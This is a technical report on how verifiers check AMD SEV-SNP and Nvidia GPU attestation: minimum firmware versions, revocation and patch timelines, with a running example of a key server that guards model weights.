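Developers learn what to check from AMD's security bulletins, such as *SEV-SNP Firmware Vulnerabilities* (AMD-SB-3007). AMD published it on 13 February 2024 to address two flaws reported by an outside researcher, Tom Dohrmann. The more serious one, which AMD rated medium, could let a privileged attacker see stale data from other VMs. The other could give a VM a wrong reading of the processor's clock.

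| | Milan | Genoa |
|---|---|---|
| Fix through the server's BIOS | MilanPI 1.0.0.C, dated 18 December 2023 | GenoaPI 1.0.0.B, dated 15 December 2023 |
| Fix on a running machine | SEV firmware 1.37.10 | SEV firmware 1.37.1E |
| Minimum SNP version number in attestation | 0x14 | 0x12 |

The prefix 0x marks a number in base 16, so in decimal the minimums are 20 for Milan and 18 for Genoa. To confirm the fix, a key server takes the following steps.

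1. It works out the product line from the report, which identifies the processor's family and model.
2. It reads the SNP firmware's number from the reported version numbers. On Milan and Genoa this is the seventh byte of an eight-byte field. On Turin, AMD moved it to the fourth byte and added a fifth component.
3. It compares the number with the minimum for that product line.
4. It obtains the VCEK certificate for that chip at exactly the reported versions, then makes the usual checks of the chain and the signature.

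If the customer's Milan server has SNP version 0x13, the report fails at step 3. If the customer presents the same machine as version 0x14, the report fails at step 4, because firmware at 0x13 cannot compute the private key for the 0x14 certificate.

A single minimum doesn't work for a mixed fleet, because 0x12 would let in Milan machines that lack the fix and 0x14 would shut out some Genoa machines that have it. The key server also has to compare each component of the eight-byte field separately. The microcode version is in the highest byte, so if the server compared the whole field as one number, a machine with new microcode and old SNP firmware could pass.

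### Which version number to trust

The report contains four sets of version numbers because AMD lets operators try out an update before committing to it. The current set describes the firmware that is running, and the committed set is the lowest version the machine can go back to. The reported set determines the signing key, and the launch set records what was running when the VM started. According to Powell's AMD conference slides, *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (2022), the reported version never exceeds the committed one, which never exceeds the current one.

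In AMD's example, a host boots with SNP firmware 1.51.1 and loads 1.51.21 provisionally. Until the host commits to the update, it can still return to 1.51.1, and the chip does not sign with a key for any version newer than the committed one. A fix loaded on a running machine therefore does not show up in attestation before the host commits to it. The operator can also hold back the reported version after an update to give VM owners time to fetch the new certificates.

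The developer has to choose whether to test the committed versions or the reported versions. Powell's slides suggest checking that the committed versions address every vulnerability the VM's owner cares about, and using the reported versions to find the right certificate. Asad and colleagues say that verifiers enforce a minimum on the reported versions. That rule is safer because only the reported versions affect the key. Someone with a key stolen from old firmware could write any committed version into a forged report, and the signature would still match the old certificate. The committed version would then be no more reliable than the self-reported version was when reports were signed with the CEK. Under the safer rule, a patched machine fails the check while its operator is holding the reported version back, but the operator can change that setting.

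The launch versions matter when a host updates its firmware while a VM is running. A VM that started before the AMD-SB-3007 fix could have had its data exposed before the update, even though a new report would show a patched machine. In the running example, the VM requests the model's key soon after it starts, so the launch and current versions will usually be the same. For later requests to the key server, the developer can also check the launch versions and require a restart if they predate the fix.

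### AMD publishes the fix but no verdict

AMD doesn't enforce the minimum of 0x14. Powell's slides describe attestation as a way to let a VM's owner, the developer in the running example, decide whether the VM is trustworthy.

Intel gives verifiers signed data from which their software can work out a status, but AMD doesn't seem to publish anything comparable. Its specification of January 2025 defines only three kinds of request to the key distribution service: for a chip's certificate, for the certificates above it, and for the revocation list. *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a page by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lists the same three and adds that the output is raw certificate data. In August 2026, AMD's list of its specifications included no signed list of acceptable versions. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) is a draft of a standard data format for SEV-SNP attestation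 that AMD or anybody else could use to publish such a list.

The minimum versions are therefore in security bulletins, and somebody has to copy them into the key server's policy. Unlike Intel, AMD has no default data track that runs 12 months behind, so a developer who reads the bulletin on the day of disclosure can enforce the fix that day.

The drawback is that the minimum version stays the same until someone reads the bulletin and raises it. A key server configured in February 2024 to require 0x14 on Milan would still accept 0x14 in October 2026 if nobody had changed the setting, whatever AMD had fixed in the meantime. An Intel verifier on the slow track, by contrast, will eventually return OutOfDate for an unpatched machine. A developer who buys verification from another company should ask which minimums it applies and how soon it changes them after a bulletin.

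### Can AMD revoke one chip?

AMD publishes a certificate revocation list (CRL) for each product line. According to AMD's specification, the list follows the usual CRL standard, which identifies certificates by serial number, but every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. These certificates last seven years, and AMD makes a new one for each request, so the same key may have several certificates with different dates and the same serial number.

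AMD's specification does not discuss what this means for revocation, so what follows is inference. AMD could not use the list to revoke just one Milan chip, because an entry for serial number zero would apply to every VCEK certificate that Milan's ASK has signed, and the list offers no other way to single one out.

Two other details in the specification suggest that AMD designed the revocation list to revoke ASKs, which have their own serial numbers, rather than VCEKs. First, the specification allows the ARK to sign revocation lists but allows the ASK to sign only certificates. A revocation list normally covers certificates from the issuer that signed it, and the ARK issues the ASK's certificate, not the VCEK's. Second, the ARK and ASK certificates include the address of the revocation list, but the fields AMD specifies for the VCEK certificate do not.

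AMD has not published a statement that settles the matter, and in August 2026 its list of documents still gave the January 2025 revision as the latest. The closest available is a second-hand account in the documentation of *go-sev-guest*, an open-source library for checking SEV-SNP reports. It says that after discussions with AMD, the library's developers expect AMD's revocation list never to contain a VCEK or an ARK, and to contain an ASK only in very rare circumstances. The revocation list was empty when they wrote this, and the library does not check it by default.

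Skipping the check is a poor default for a developer with valuable weights. AMD's revocation list probably can't help against a single leaked VCEK, but if AMD ever revoked an ASK, something would have gone badly wrong with a whole product line, and a key server that didn't check the list would keep releasing keys. Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration*, the documentation of a commercial verifier, describes the better practice, in which the verifier checks the list for the relevant product line at each attestation and rejects any report whose chain AMD has revoked.

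Revoking an ASK would make every machine in its product line fail attestation at any verifier that checks the revocation list. Revoking Genoa's ASK would also make Siena machines fail. AMD already makes certificates on request, so it could then create a new ASK and recertify the existing keys of every chip except the compromised one. This would in effect revoke one chip, but every verifier and every host that stores certificates would first have to fetch new ones. AMD's specification does not describe this procedure.

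AMD could take the milder step of leaving the ASK in place and no longer issuing certificates for the compromised chip. The specification doesn't mention this option either, and it would leave old certificates usable. Powell's slides describe how a host can store a VCEK certificate and hand it to the VM along with the report. A dishonest customer could therefore keep presenting a certificate downloaded earlier, for up to seven years from the date of issue. Only a key server that fetched the certificate directly from AMD every time would detect that AMD had stopped issuing it.

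The problem looks worse for VLEKs. Their certificates also have the serial number zero, so the list probably can't revoke one provider's key alone, and revoking the ASVK would invalidate the certificates of every provider that uses VLEKs on that product line. AMD holds the providers' seeds and could presumably give a provider a new one, but the old certificates would remain valid until they expired.

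On AMD chips, a developer can therefore reject many leaked keys by raising the minimum firmware version, where other systems would need revocation. This works whenever a key leaked through a firmware flaw that AMD has since fixed, even if the developer doesn't know which chips leaked. No minimum version excludes a key leaked from a fully patched chip, but the developer can refuse the chip itself. The VCEK certificate contains the chip's identifier, which the holder of a stolen VCEK cannot change, so the key server can keep its own list of blocked chips or accept only chips that the customer registered with the developer beforehand. A list of blocked chips covers only the leaks that the developer knows about, and AMD's revocation list is unlikely to reveal them.

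## How does Nvidia withdraw trust from a GPU or its firmware?

Nvidia can withdraw trust from one GPU by revoking its certificate, or from one version of the driver or firmware by revoking the RIM for that version. Either change can reach verifiers within about a day. But Nvidia's checks do not reject a version just because a newer one exists, so developers have to set their own minimum versions, as they do for AMD.

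### The GPU's keys and certificates

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private identity key into each GPU and issues a device identity certificate for it. Each time the GPU starts, according to Gu and colleagues, its permanent boot code checks the first piece of updatable firmware, measures certain fuses that Nvidia set at the factory, and derives an attestation key from the measurements. The GPU signs a certificate for the attestation key with its identity key, and signs reports with the attestation key.

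The verifier gets these two certificates from the GPU. It gets the other three in the chain (the provisioner, model and root certificates) from the driver.

The GPU's certificates effectively never expire. In a sample attestation result in Intel's (2026) guide to GPU attestation, the certificate chain's expiry date is 31 December 9999. The GPU's identity key is also permanent, so a firmware update could not replace a leaked key. Anyone with the key could impersonate that GPU to an honest confidential VM and receive the model weights until Nvidia revoked the certificate.

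### Comparing the GPU with two manifests

The GPU's report contains its measurements and the versions of its driver and VBIOS, which is firmware stored on the graphics card that helps to start it. The driver runs inside the confidential VM but also supplies some of the GPU's firmware, so the measurements depend on both versions and the verifier needs a RIM for each.

1. It reads the two versions from the report and downloads the RIM for each from Nvidia.
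2. It checks each file's format, its signature and its certificate chain, and asks Nvidia whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
3. It combines the expected values from the two files. If both files contain an active value for the same measurement, verification fails.
4. It compares the GPU's measurements with the expected values. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

A match shows that a GPU runs the VBIOS version it reports, but not that this version is recent or free of flaws. Intel's data would mark an old version as out of date, but Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything that Nvidia's verification software reports, includes no such status. It does include the driver and VBIOS versions, which the key server can compare with minimums that the developer chooses.

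Nvidia's release notes of August 2025 list minimum VBIOS versions for confidential mode, which a developer can use as a starting point (Nvidia, 2025). The minimum is 96.00.D9 for H100 and H200 GPUs, 96.00.D0 for the H20 and 96.00.5E for the H800. Version 96.00.D9 comes with release 1.8.0 of the firmware for HGX, Nvidia's multi-GPU server platform. A developer has to set the minimum for each model, even though all four GPUs belong to the Hopper generation. The release notes don't link these versions to particular vulnerabilities, so a developer still has to read Nvidia's security bulletins to know when to raise the minimums.

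### Revoking one GPU or a whole version

A Hopper GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but an old version with a known flaw also has a genuine signature. Attestation has to detect the old version because, as Gu and colleagues note, the signature check at startup cannot show whether Nvidia has since revoked the firmware. Their threat model assumes that an attacker can install a different VBIOS.

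Nvidia's advice to users depends on which check fails. The table combines two editions of its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the common edition and the one for Nvidia's Python software.

| Cause of the failure | GPUs affected | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain | One GPU, or every GPU below the revoked certificate | Stop using the device and replace it |
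| Nvidia has revoked the RIM for a driver or VBIOS version | Every GPU running that version | Switch to an unrevoked version |
| The RIM's certificate has expired | Every GPU running that version | Update to a version with a valid certificate |
| The measurements do not match | Usually one GPU | Reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again; if it still fails, stop using it |

To revoke trust in one GPU, Nvidia would revoke its device identity certificate, because the GPU itself issues the attestation certificate below it. Nvidia's OCSP service identifies certificates by issuer and serial number, so one GPU's certificate can fail the check without affecting other GPUs. AMD probably cannot do this with its revocation list. Revoking a certificate higher in the chain would affect many more GPUs. The model certificate, judging by its name, covers a whole GPU model.

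Revoking a single GPU can still stop a whole server. In Nvidia's August 2025 release, the ordinary confidential mode allows one GPU per confidential VM. Protected PCIe, the mode for larger models, supports only one arrangement, in which one VM gets eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. If Nvidia revoked one of the eight, the customer in the running example could not continue with seven in that mode and would have to wait for a replacement.

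Revoking a version affects every customer who runs it, and there is no default grace period like Intel's. The advice to switch to an unrevoked version implies that each RIM has its own signing certificate, since Nvidia could not otherwise revoke one version without affecting others. A customer can install another VBIOS itself, but in the running example the driver is part of the developer's VM image. If Nvidia revoked that driver version, the developer would have to build an image with a different driver and change the measurement that its key server expects. Until then no customer could obtain the model's key, so the developer should keep a tested image with another driver version ready.

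Certificate expiry also retires old versions, even those without a security flaw. In Intel's sample result from the newer Blackwell generation of GPUs, the certificate for the VBIOS RIM expires in October 2027 and the one for the driver RIM in December 2027. Unless Nvidia re-signs those files, machines on these versions will start to fail attestation then.

There appears to be no public case of Nvidia revoking a GPU's certificate or a firmware version because of a flaw or a leaked key. Nvidia's documentation explains what users should do after a revocation but doesn't mention one happening, which is weak evidence that none has. Nvidia could revoke individual GPUs without outsiders noticing, because an OCSP service gives the status of only the certificate that the client names, whereas anybody can count the entries in a revocation list. Nvidia's device certificate site lists a page for reporting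 a compromise (Nvidia, 2023), but developers have no public case from which to estimate how quickly Nvidia would act on a report.

### Versions on hold and the limit on rollback

Nvidia can also suspend a version. The OCSP response is then "revoked" with the reason "certificate hold", which the issuer can later lift. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a web page of supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential mode, gives the status of each RIM and labels suspended ones CERTHOLD.

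By default, Nvidia's local verifier does not accept a RIM whose certificate is on hold. Nvidia's *Usage*, a page of instructions for the verifier, describes an option called "allow_hold_cert" that lets attestation continue. The option covers only RIM certificates, so it would not help a GPU whose own certificate was on hold, and it does not apply to permanent revocations. If Nvidia lifts the hold, affected machines should pass attestation again without any change.

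If a developer allows held versions, its key server should check more than the overall result. Nvidia's software adds a warning when it finds a certificate on hold, and gives the reason for any revocation. A key server that checked only for a pass could release the model's key without the developer noticing the warning. The matrix's notes do not explain why Nvidia would suspend a version, so for valuable weights it is safer to refuse held versions until Nvidia gives its reason. In the running example, the customer cannot turn on the option to allow held versions, as long as the CPU's measurement covers the verifier and its settings.

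Nvidia has limited rollback in one case, by not supporting a return from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. "Not supported" is Nvidia's wording, and it doesn't make clear whether the hardware blocks the downgrade, so the key server should still check the VBIOS version. The limit also does not affect a customer who never installed 1.8.0. It may discourage updates, because an operator who finds a fault in the new firmware has no supported way to go back. Such faults do occur. For example, Nvidia advises against release 1.6.0 for Protected PCIe because GPUs could drop off the server's internal connection during startup.

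### Three services and a 24-hour answer

Nvidia runs three online services for attestation. The RIM service supplies the manifests, the OCSP service gives the revocation status of certificates, and the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) does the whole verification and returns a signed result. A developer can send the GPU's report to NRAS or run a local verifier. According to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the local verifier does the comparison itself but still gets the manifests and revocation status from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the local verifier recommends running it through the company's software development kit (SDK) in production.

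NRAS returns an error and no claims about the GPU if a certificate is revoked, if its OCSP status is "unknown", or if NRAS cannot reach the OCSP service. A key server that requires a positive result will therefore withhold the key in all three cases.

Refusing means that an outage at Nvidia can stop a developer from releasing keys to honest customers. Intel's Trust Authority, which can check a CPU and up to eight GPUs in one request, normally forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS and issues no result if NRAS is unavailable. The nonce may also expire after a long delay, so Intel recommends that client software retry. A local verifier avoids the call to NRAS but still depends on the other two services.

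Access also depends on Nvidia's terms. Nvidia's *API Documentation* for the OCSP service states that customers without an enterprise licence may use the attestation services only for development, and must buy one before including the services in a paid service. Nvidia has told users to create accounts and prepare to send access keys, because it plans to make authentication compulsory. A developer should arrange the licence and authentication before customers depend on the model.

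The OCSP documentation includes a sample answer that Nvidia's server signed on 11 September 2024 and that was valid for 24 hours. According to Nvidia's *OCSP Client*, a reference page for the SDK, the software can store an answer until it expires or reaches a limit set by the developer, whichever comes first. If a key server stores a "good" answer at 09:30 on Monday and Nvidia revokes the certificate at 10:00, the server could, with no shorter limit, accept the GPU until 09:30 on Tuesday. With a one-hour limit, it would check again at 10:30 on Monday. Intel's revocation lists, by comparison, can stay in use for 30 days.

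Stored answers are also a risk when the verifier runs inside the customer's server, where the customer controls the network. The customer could record a "good" answer before a revocation and replay it afterwards. By default, Nvidia's local verifier prevents this by putting a nonce in each OCSP request, and its results show whether the nonce in the answer matched. If a developer turns the nonce off, the customer could replay the old answer for up to a day after the revocation.

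Storing manifests requires less care. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* notes that Nvidia's RIM service doesn't specify how long to store a file, so each client decides. An old manifest does little harm if the verifier still checks its certificate with OCSP each time, because a revocation appears in the OCSP response, not in the manifest.

Nvidia also has to protect the key that signs OCSP answers. The certificate for the server that signed the sample answer is valid for three years, until 31 October 2026, and Nvidia marked it so that verifiers need not check whether it has been revoked. This is common, since a verifier would otherwise need an OCSP answer about the OCSP server itself. But if the server's key leaked, verifiers would accept forged answers until the certificate expired or Nvidia got them to reject it by other means.

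### Sites without an internet connection

A local verifier at an isolated site can load both manifests from disk, but attestation fails because its OCSP requests go unanswered. Nvidia offers Trust Outpost for such sites, which Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes as an on-premises system that stores manifests and OCSP data. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it.

The customer cannot forge Nvidia's answers, because Nvidia signs them, but whoever runs the cache decides when to refresh it. A stored answer cannot contain a nonce the verifier has just made, so the verifier would have to rely on the answer's expiry time and its own clock. If Nvidia's signed answers are still valid for 24 hours, an isolated site needs a fresh batch every day or a verifier that tolerates expired answers. Nvidia's short description does not explain how Trust Outpost handles this, so a developer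 should ask before agreeing to an isolated installation. A longer validity period would make the site easier to run, but it would extend the time during which a revoked GPU could still obtain the model's key.

### When genuine GPUs failed attestation

Attestation can also fail on a GPU that works normally. Nvidia describes such a case in an advisory about HBM3, the memory inside the package of some Hopper GPUs. To avoid unnecessary returns, Nvidia introduced a repair that permanently disables faulty memory channels by setting fuses in the chip. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and older drivers do not recognise the new values as valid, so attestation fails with a measurement mismatch.

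The advisory lists five affected drivers, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and recommends 550.127.05 or later. Its title gives a narrower range that ends at 550.90.12, so a developer should rely on the recommended version. Nvidia says these failures are not a security vulnerability and suggests that users show the advisory to their security teams.

A verifier reports the same kind of mismatch for a repaired GPU as for a tampered one. Nvidia's general guidance is to stop using a system if the mismatch persists with supported software in production mode, so an operator who had not seen the advisory could have replaced a sound GPU.

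A developer whose customer reports this problem should not relax the comparison, because a customer who had altered its GPU could give the same explanation. Changing the driver is a better test, because a repaired GPU should pass with 550.127.05 and one that still fails has some other problem. The customer in the running example cannot make this change alone, because the developer supplies the driver inside the VM image.

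### Why the GPU's proof depends on the CPU

A GPU's report contains evidence about the GPU, but the confidential VM decrypts the weights before the GPU receives them. In the exchange between driver and GPU that Gu and colleagues describe, the GPU has no way to check that the driver is running in a confidential VM. Intel therefore says that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE, and recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together.

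A customer with a leaked CPU key can forge CPU reports and run an ordinary VM, which it can read, next to a genuine GPU in confidential mode. Nvidia's services will correctly report that the GPU's certificate is good and that its measurements match. If the key server also accepts the forged CPU report, it will send the model's key to software that the customer controls. TEE.fail showed in 2025 that a compromised CPU key undermines Nvidia's attestation in this way.

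Moving the GPU check from the VM to the developer's own key server would stop the customer from faking the result, but it would not solve this problem. A valid GPU report with a fresh nonce shows only that a genuine GPU responded recently. Only trustworthy software in the VM can ensure that the weights go to that GPU and nowhere else, so the key server should verify the CPU's report first and reject the GPU's evidence if that check fails.

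The developer also cannot rely on the GPU's ready state instead of attestation. In full confidential mode, the driver refuses work until the user or Nvidia's software marks the GPU as ready. According to Nvidia's 2025 release notes, a GPU in developer-tools mode, which is meant for debugging, is already marked as ready when it starts. Attestation detects that mode and fails.

Nvidia has no useful remedy when a CPU key leaks. The GPU's key is still secure, and revoking its certificate would not stop the customer from using the same CPU key with another GPU. Only the CPU's vendor could revoke the leaked key, so the developer's exposure depends on Intel's or AMD's procedures, however recently it has checked with Nvidia.

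## How long does a fix take to reach the attestation check?

For four recent sets of flaws in AMD and Intel processors, the vendor released a fix between about six weeks and six and a half months before it disclosed the flaws to the public. Developers usually learned which version to require only on the day of disclosure, and for one AMD flaw they learned it six weeks after disclosure. Server makers and operators then needed more time, so it can easily take half a year from a researcher's report until a machine can prove it has the fix.

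### From the researcher to the key server

EntrySign was a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode updates. It let anyone with administrator rights on a host load altered microcode and break the protection of SEV-SNP VMs there. Google's researchers found it, and Solar Designer (2025) reproduced Google's advisory, including its dates, in *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a message to the oss-security mailing list.

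Researchers decide how long a flaw stays secret. Google reported EntrySign to AMD on 25 September 2024 and disclosed it publicly on 3 February 2025, under what it called a one-off exception to its usual disclosure policy. It planned to hold back the full details until 5 March to give users time to re-establish trust in their machines. Waiting gives the vendor time to prepare, but it leaves machines exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

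AMD took 83 days to produce a fix, which it gave to its customers under embargo on 17 December 2024. Publication followed 48 days later, though Google counted 46 in its advisory. A vendor can also finish fixes for some products long after others. According to AMD's bulletin, the firmware for Milan and Genoa was ready in mid-December. AMD added Zen 5, the design used in Turin, to the bulletin only on 7 April 2025, with a fix due that month. The bulletin gives attestation values for Milan and Genoa but none for Turin, so a developer with customers on Turin could not have used it to set a minimum for that chip.

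AMD's dates are when it gave firmware to server makers. Each maker then builds, tests and publishes its own BIOS, and a reseller may test it again. Thomas-Krenn, a server seller, offers updates it has tested itself on its page *Security advisories on Intel products 2026.1 IPU*, and refers customers who want a newer version to Asus, Supermicro or Gigabyte.

In January 2025 Asus revealed the EntrySign flaw about two weeks before the agreed disclosure date by mentioning the fix in the release notes for a beta BIOS. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers who had found the flaw, wrote on the mailing list that this was the first time he had been allowed to see the patch.

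Next, the operator has to install the BIOS and reboot, and one who hopes to exploit the flaw may put this off indefinitely. Delay also makes later fixes harder to install. According to AMD's bulletin, a Milan server with a BIOS older than MilanPI 1.0.0.F cannot load newer microcode while running. An operator who skipped the BIOS updates of late 2024 could not load the next microcode fix on a running server.

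The vendor's signed data adds delay mainly on Intel machines, where a verifier on the default track receives it 12 months late.

The last step is updating the verifier's policy. The developer can delay this step by leaving the policy's minimum versions unchanged, and AMD can delay it by publishing the new ones late. On 15 January 2026, AMD disclosed StackWarp, a flaw that could let a malicious host tamper with the execution of a confidential VM. It added the values to check in attestation on 27 February, 43 days later, according to the revision history of its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. A developer who knew AMD's numbering could have worked them out sooner, because each value is the last byte of the microcode version that AMD had already listed.

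### Four fixes, by date

The table counts from the day the vendor released the fix, because AMD's bulletins don't say when researchers reported a flaw. The dates for Fabricked, a flaw that could let a privileged attacker undermine the integrity of SEV-SNP VMs, come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026). The Intel dates come from *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's review of TDX. The module versions come from Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*.

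| Flaw and processor | Fix released | Version to require | Public disclosure | Days from fix to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign, Milan | 13 Dec 2024 | SNP firmware 0x18 | 3 Feb 2025 | 52 |
| EntrySign, Genoa | 16 Dec 2024 | SNP firmware 0x17 | 3 Feb 2025 | 49 |
| StackWarp, Milan | 14 Jul 2025 | Microcode 0xDE | 15 Jan 2026 | 185 |
| StackWarp, Genoa | 14 Jul 2025 | Microcode 0x56 | 15 Jan 2026 | 185 |
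| StackWarp, Turin | 30 Jun 2025 | Microcode 0x51 | 15 Jan 2026 | 199 |
| Fabricked, Milan | 2 Dec 2025 | SNP firmware 0x1D | 14 Apr 2026 | 133 |
| Fabricked, Genoa | 15 Dec 2025 | SNP firmware 0x1C | 14 Apr 2026 | 120 |
| Fabricked, Turin | 26 Nov 2025 | SNP firmware 0x5 | 14 Apr 2026 | 139 |
| Google's TDX findings, 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon | Sep to Dec 2025 | TDX module 1.5.24 | 10 Feb 2026 | 41 to 162 |
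| Google's TDX findings, Xeon 6 with P-cores | Sep to Dec 2025 | TDX module 2.0.14 | 10 Feb 2026 | 41 to 162 |

Researchers at ETH Zurich reported Fabricked in August 2025, about eight months before its disclosure, and AMD's fix was ready for roughly half of that time. Flaws are sometimes disclosed before every affected product has a fix. When AMD published the Fabricked bulletin, it had no fixed version for its embedded EPYC 9005 processors, only a target of April 2026.

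A long gap between a fix and its security bulletin helps operators who install updates routinely, because their machines are patched before attackers read about the flaw. It does little for a developer who sets minimum versions from those bulletins. The microcode that fixed StackWarp was available from July 2025, but developers had no bulletin telling them to require it until January 2026, and unpatched machines kept receiving keys.

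Severity ratings can extend the delay. AMD rated the StackWarp flaw low under one scoring system and medium under another. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers who found it as saying attackers could steal keys and passwords from a confidential VM. A developer who changes the attestation policy only after high-severity bulletins would not have changed it for StackWarp.

The minimum can also differ between chips in the same AMD series. In the EPYC 7003 series, the microcode minimum for StackWarp is 0xDE on Milan but 0x47 on Milan-X. The two chips' identification codes differ only in the last digit, called the stepping. If a developer applied 0x47 to both, an ordinary Milan server with microcode 0xDB would pass, even though 0xDB fixes EntrySign but not StackWarp. The key server therefore needs the stepping as well as the family and model.

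### When the fix works and attestation cannot show it

A fix becomes visible in attestation only when it changes a version number in the report and the verifier has a rule about that number.

AMD fixed EntrySign with new microcode that stopped the processor from loading altered updates. On some platforms, AMD also had to issue new SEV firmware so that SEV-SNP attestation could show the fix, and the operator had to update the BIOS and reboot. On Milan, the new microcode is version 0x0A0011DB, and firmware version 1.37.1D raises the reported SNP number to 0x18. According to AMD, a host with the new microcode and the old firmware would have the mitigation but fail a check for 0x18. AMD also fixed the microcode on the first two EPYC generations, but their signing key does not change, so a remote party has no reliable way to confirm the update.

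The StackWarp fix was easier to attest because it was in the microcode, whose version number the attestation report already contains. AMD offered operators either a standalone microcode update or a complete firmware package through the server maker. On Genoa, the complete package, GenoaPI 1.0.0.H, also fixed Fabricked, a flaw AMD did not disclose until four months after releasing the package. An operator who loaded only the microcode met the minimum version for StackWarp but stayed exposed to Fabricked, for which AMD lists no microcode fix.

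A developer who required only microcode 0x56 on Genoa would have accepted both kinds of machine. The SNP number in the same report would have distinguished them, if the developer had known to check it. Developers could avoid this problem by watching which versions up-to-date customers report and raising the minimum to match after a few weeks, without waiting for a bulletin. That policy would also reject some honest customers for lacking updates that fix nothing important.

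On Intel machines, the delay usually comes from the signed data. Intel supplied fixed TDX modules between September and December 2025 and began the TCB recovery after the disclosure on 10 February 2026. Before that date, Intel's data did not reflect Google's findings, so verifiers relying on it had no new reason to treat a host with the old module as out of date.

Developers can sometimes use a different check to protect themselves until a fix arrives. The most serious flaw in Google's review could let a malicious host take over a confidential VM, but only if the VM's owner had allowed migration (moving the VM to another host). The attestation report includes this setting, and Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to confirm that migration is off until the fix has reached every host. In the running example, the developer builds the VM for one server, so they can refuse any report with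 migration on. The other four flaws could leak the TDX module's own memory, and turning migration off does not fix them all.

Even after the fix, migration weakens attestation, because a VM could start on a patched host, receive the model's key, and then move to an unpatched host. Swidowski and colleagues therefore recommend that customers who need migration review the migration policy and set minimum version numbers for the destination.

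CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026), a release from the German research centre that found the StackWarp flaw, recommends installing the available updates and temporarily disabling hyperthreading for VMs with high integrity requirements. This stopgap suits a cloud company that wants to protect its customers. A developer whose customer owns the server would need proof that hyperthreading was off, because the customer gains nothing from a restriction that only protects the developer.

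### Can anyone trust a report from a machine with altered microcode?

AMD had told users to confirm the EntrySign fix by checking the attestation report from inside the VM. Two days after Google published EntrySign, Bachmeyer (2025) asked in the same oss-security thread how the VM could know that it was really checking the report, and not receiving whatever answer an attacker wanted it to see. An attacker exploiting EntrySign would control both the hypervisor and the microcode, which helps to carry out the VM's own instructions.

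pointard (2025) replied that the processor signs the report for somebody else to verify on another machine. The signing key, the VCEK, depends on the microcode version, so old microcode should not be able to produce a signature for a new version. Bachmeyer agreed that remote verification settled the matter for the VM's owner, but objected to the second point. If the key depended on the microcode, he reasoned, it must be stored somewhere in the microcode, and anyone who decrypted the microcode could extract it.

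Someone who decrypted an AMD microcode update would learn how it works but would not get a signing key, because the chip derives the key from its own root seed, which is not in the microcode.

It is less clear whether the chip can rely on the microcode's version number. EntrySign let an attacker write arbitrary microcode, and an altered update might carry a higher version number than the real one. If the chip accepted that number, it could derive the key for a version it was not running. AMD's bulletin doesn't discuss this, but it gives the SNP firmware number as the value to check on Milan and Genoa, and Google's advisory also points to the SNP values. That choice makes sense if the microcode's number was unreliable on an unpatched machine.

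The SNP number is harder to fake. The SEV firmware runs on the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor inside the chip. On Milan, the firmware's version enters the key derivation before the microcode's version, so a server with SNP number 0x17 cannot compute a key for 0x18, whatever its microcode version appears to be. TechSpot reports that AMD's patches use the Secure Processor to replace the faulty check before the main cores can process altered microcode. A valid signature at 0x18 should therefore mean that the new check was in place when the machine started.

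If this reading is right, the StackWarp minimum is useful only together with the EntrySign minimum. A Milan server that reports microcode 0xDE and SNP number 0x17 might have the StackWarp fix, or it might have altered microcode that reports a false version. A key server should require both minimums, since only a machine with the EntrySign fix reliably reports its microcode version.

Versioned keys protect a developer only after the developer raises its minimum version. Between September 2024 and February 2025, when few people outside Google and AMD knew of EntrySign, developers had no published reason to do so. The update also cannot recover anything, such as model weights, that the operator copied before the customer installed it. Versioned keys also depend on the root seed staying secret.

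### Unpatched machines that passed

The best-known measurements of this delay are now historical. For *SoK: SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six computer makers and searched them for the microcode that fixed six SGX flaws that Intel disclosed between 2018 and 2020. They found about 5,300 cases in which an update fixed one of these flaws on a particular product for the first time.

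The typical maker took 52 days after disclosure to release a fix for half of its affected products. HP was the fastest, with a median of 25 days, and Lenovo the slowest, with 125. Some products got the fix before disclosure and others many months afterwards. These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes every patchable product had received its fix by the end of the survey. They also measure only when an update became available. The researchers could not see how many owners installed one but suspected many did not.

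The same work shows that attestation added to the delay. Microsoft released Windows updates containing the microcode within a week of disclosure for three of the six flaws, and within 83 days for the rest. But Windows loaded the microcode too late during startup to change the version number used in attestation, so owners still needed a BIOS update before their machines could pass.

BIOS updates were slower still on AMD machines. After a new microcode version first appeared in any BIOS, the median time for it to spread to other products was 61 days for Intel and 98 for AMD. These figures cover all microcode, including versions that did not fix a security flaw. Lenovo's median for AMD was 1,043 days, though van Schaik and colleagues thought this might be an artefact of their method.

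A developer who gave customers a grace period of 45 days from disclosure would have locked out more than half of the affected products from the typical maker in the survey before a BIOS fix existed for them. The developer could reduce the problem by asking which server the customer plans to buy and how quickly its maker has released past updates.

Van Schaik and colleagues also found that unpatched machines still received the best attestation status two months after Intel disclosed a group of SGX flaws on 9 August 2022. Intel had planned to complete the TCB recovery by 7 March 2023. After the researchers contacted it, Intel moved the recovery to an earlier date for some platforms, 29 November 2022, which was 112 days after disclosure. Popular servers and desktops followed in January 2023.

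The researchers used that interval to test Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its users' transactions private. The network gave each approved machine the same master secret. The researchers bought a vulnerable server, which passed attestation because Intel's data did not yet mark it as insecure. They then recovered the master secret, which could decrypt all of the network's private transactions since its launch.

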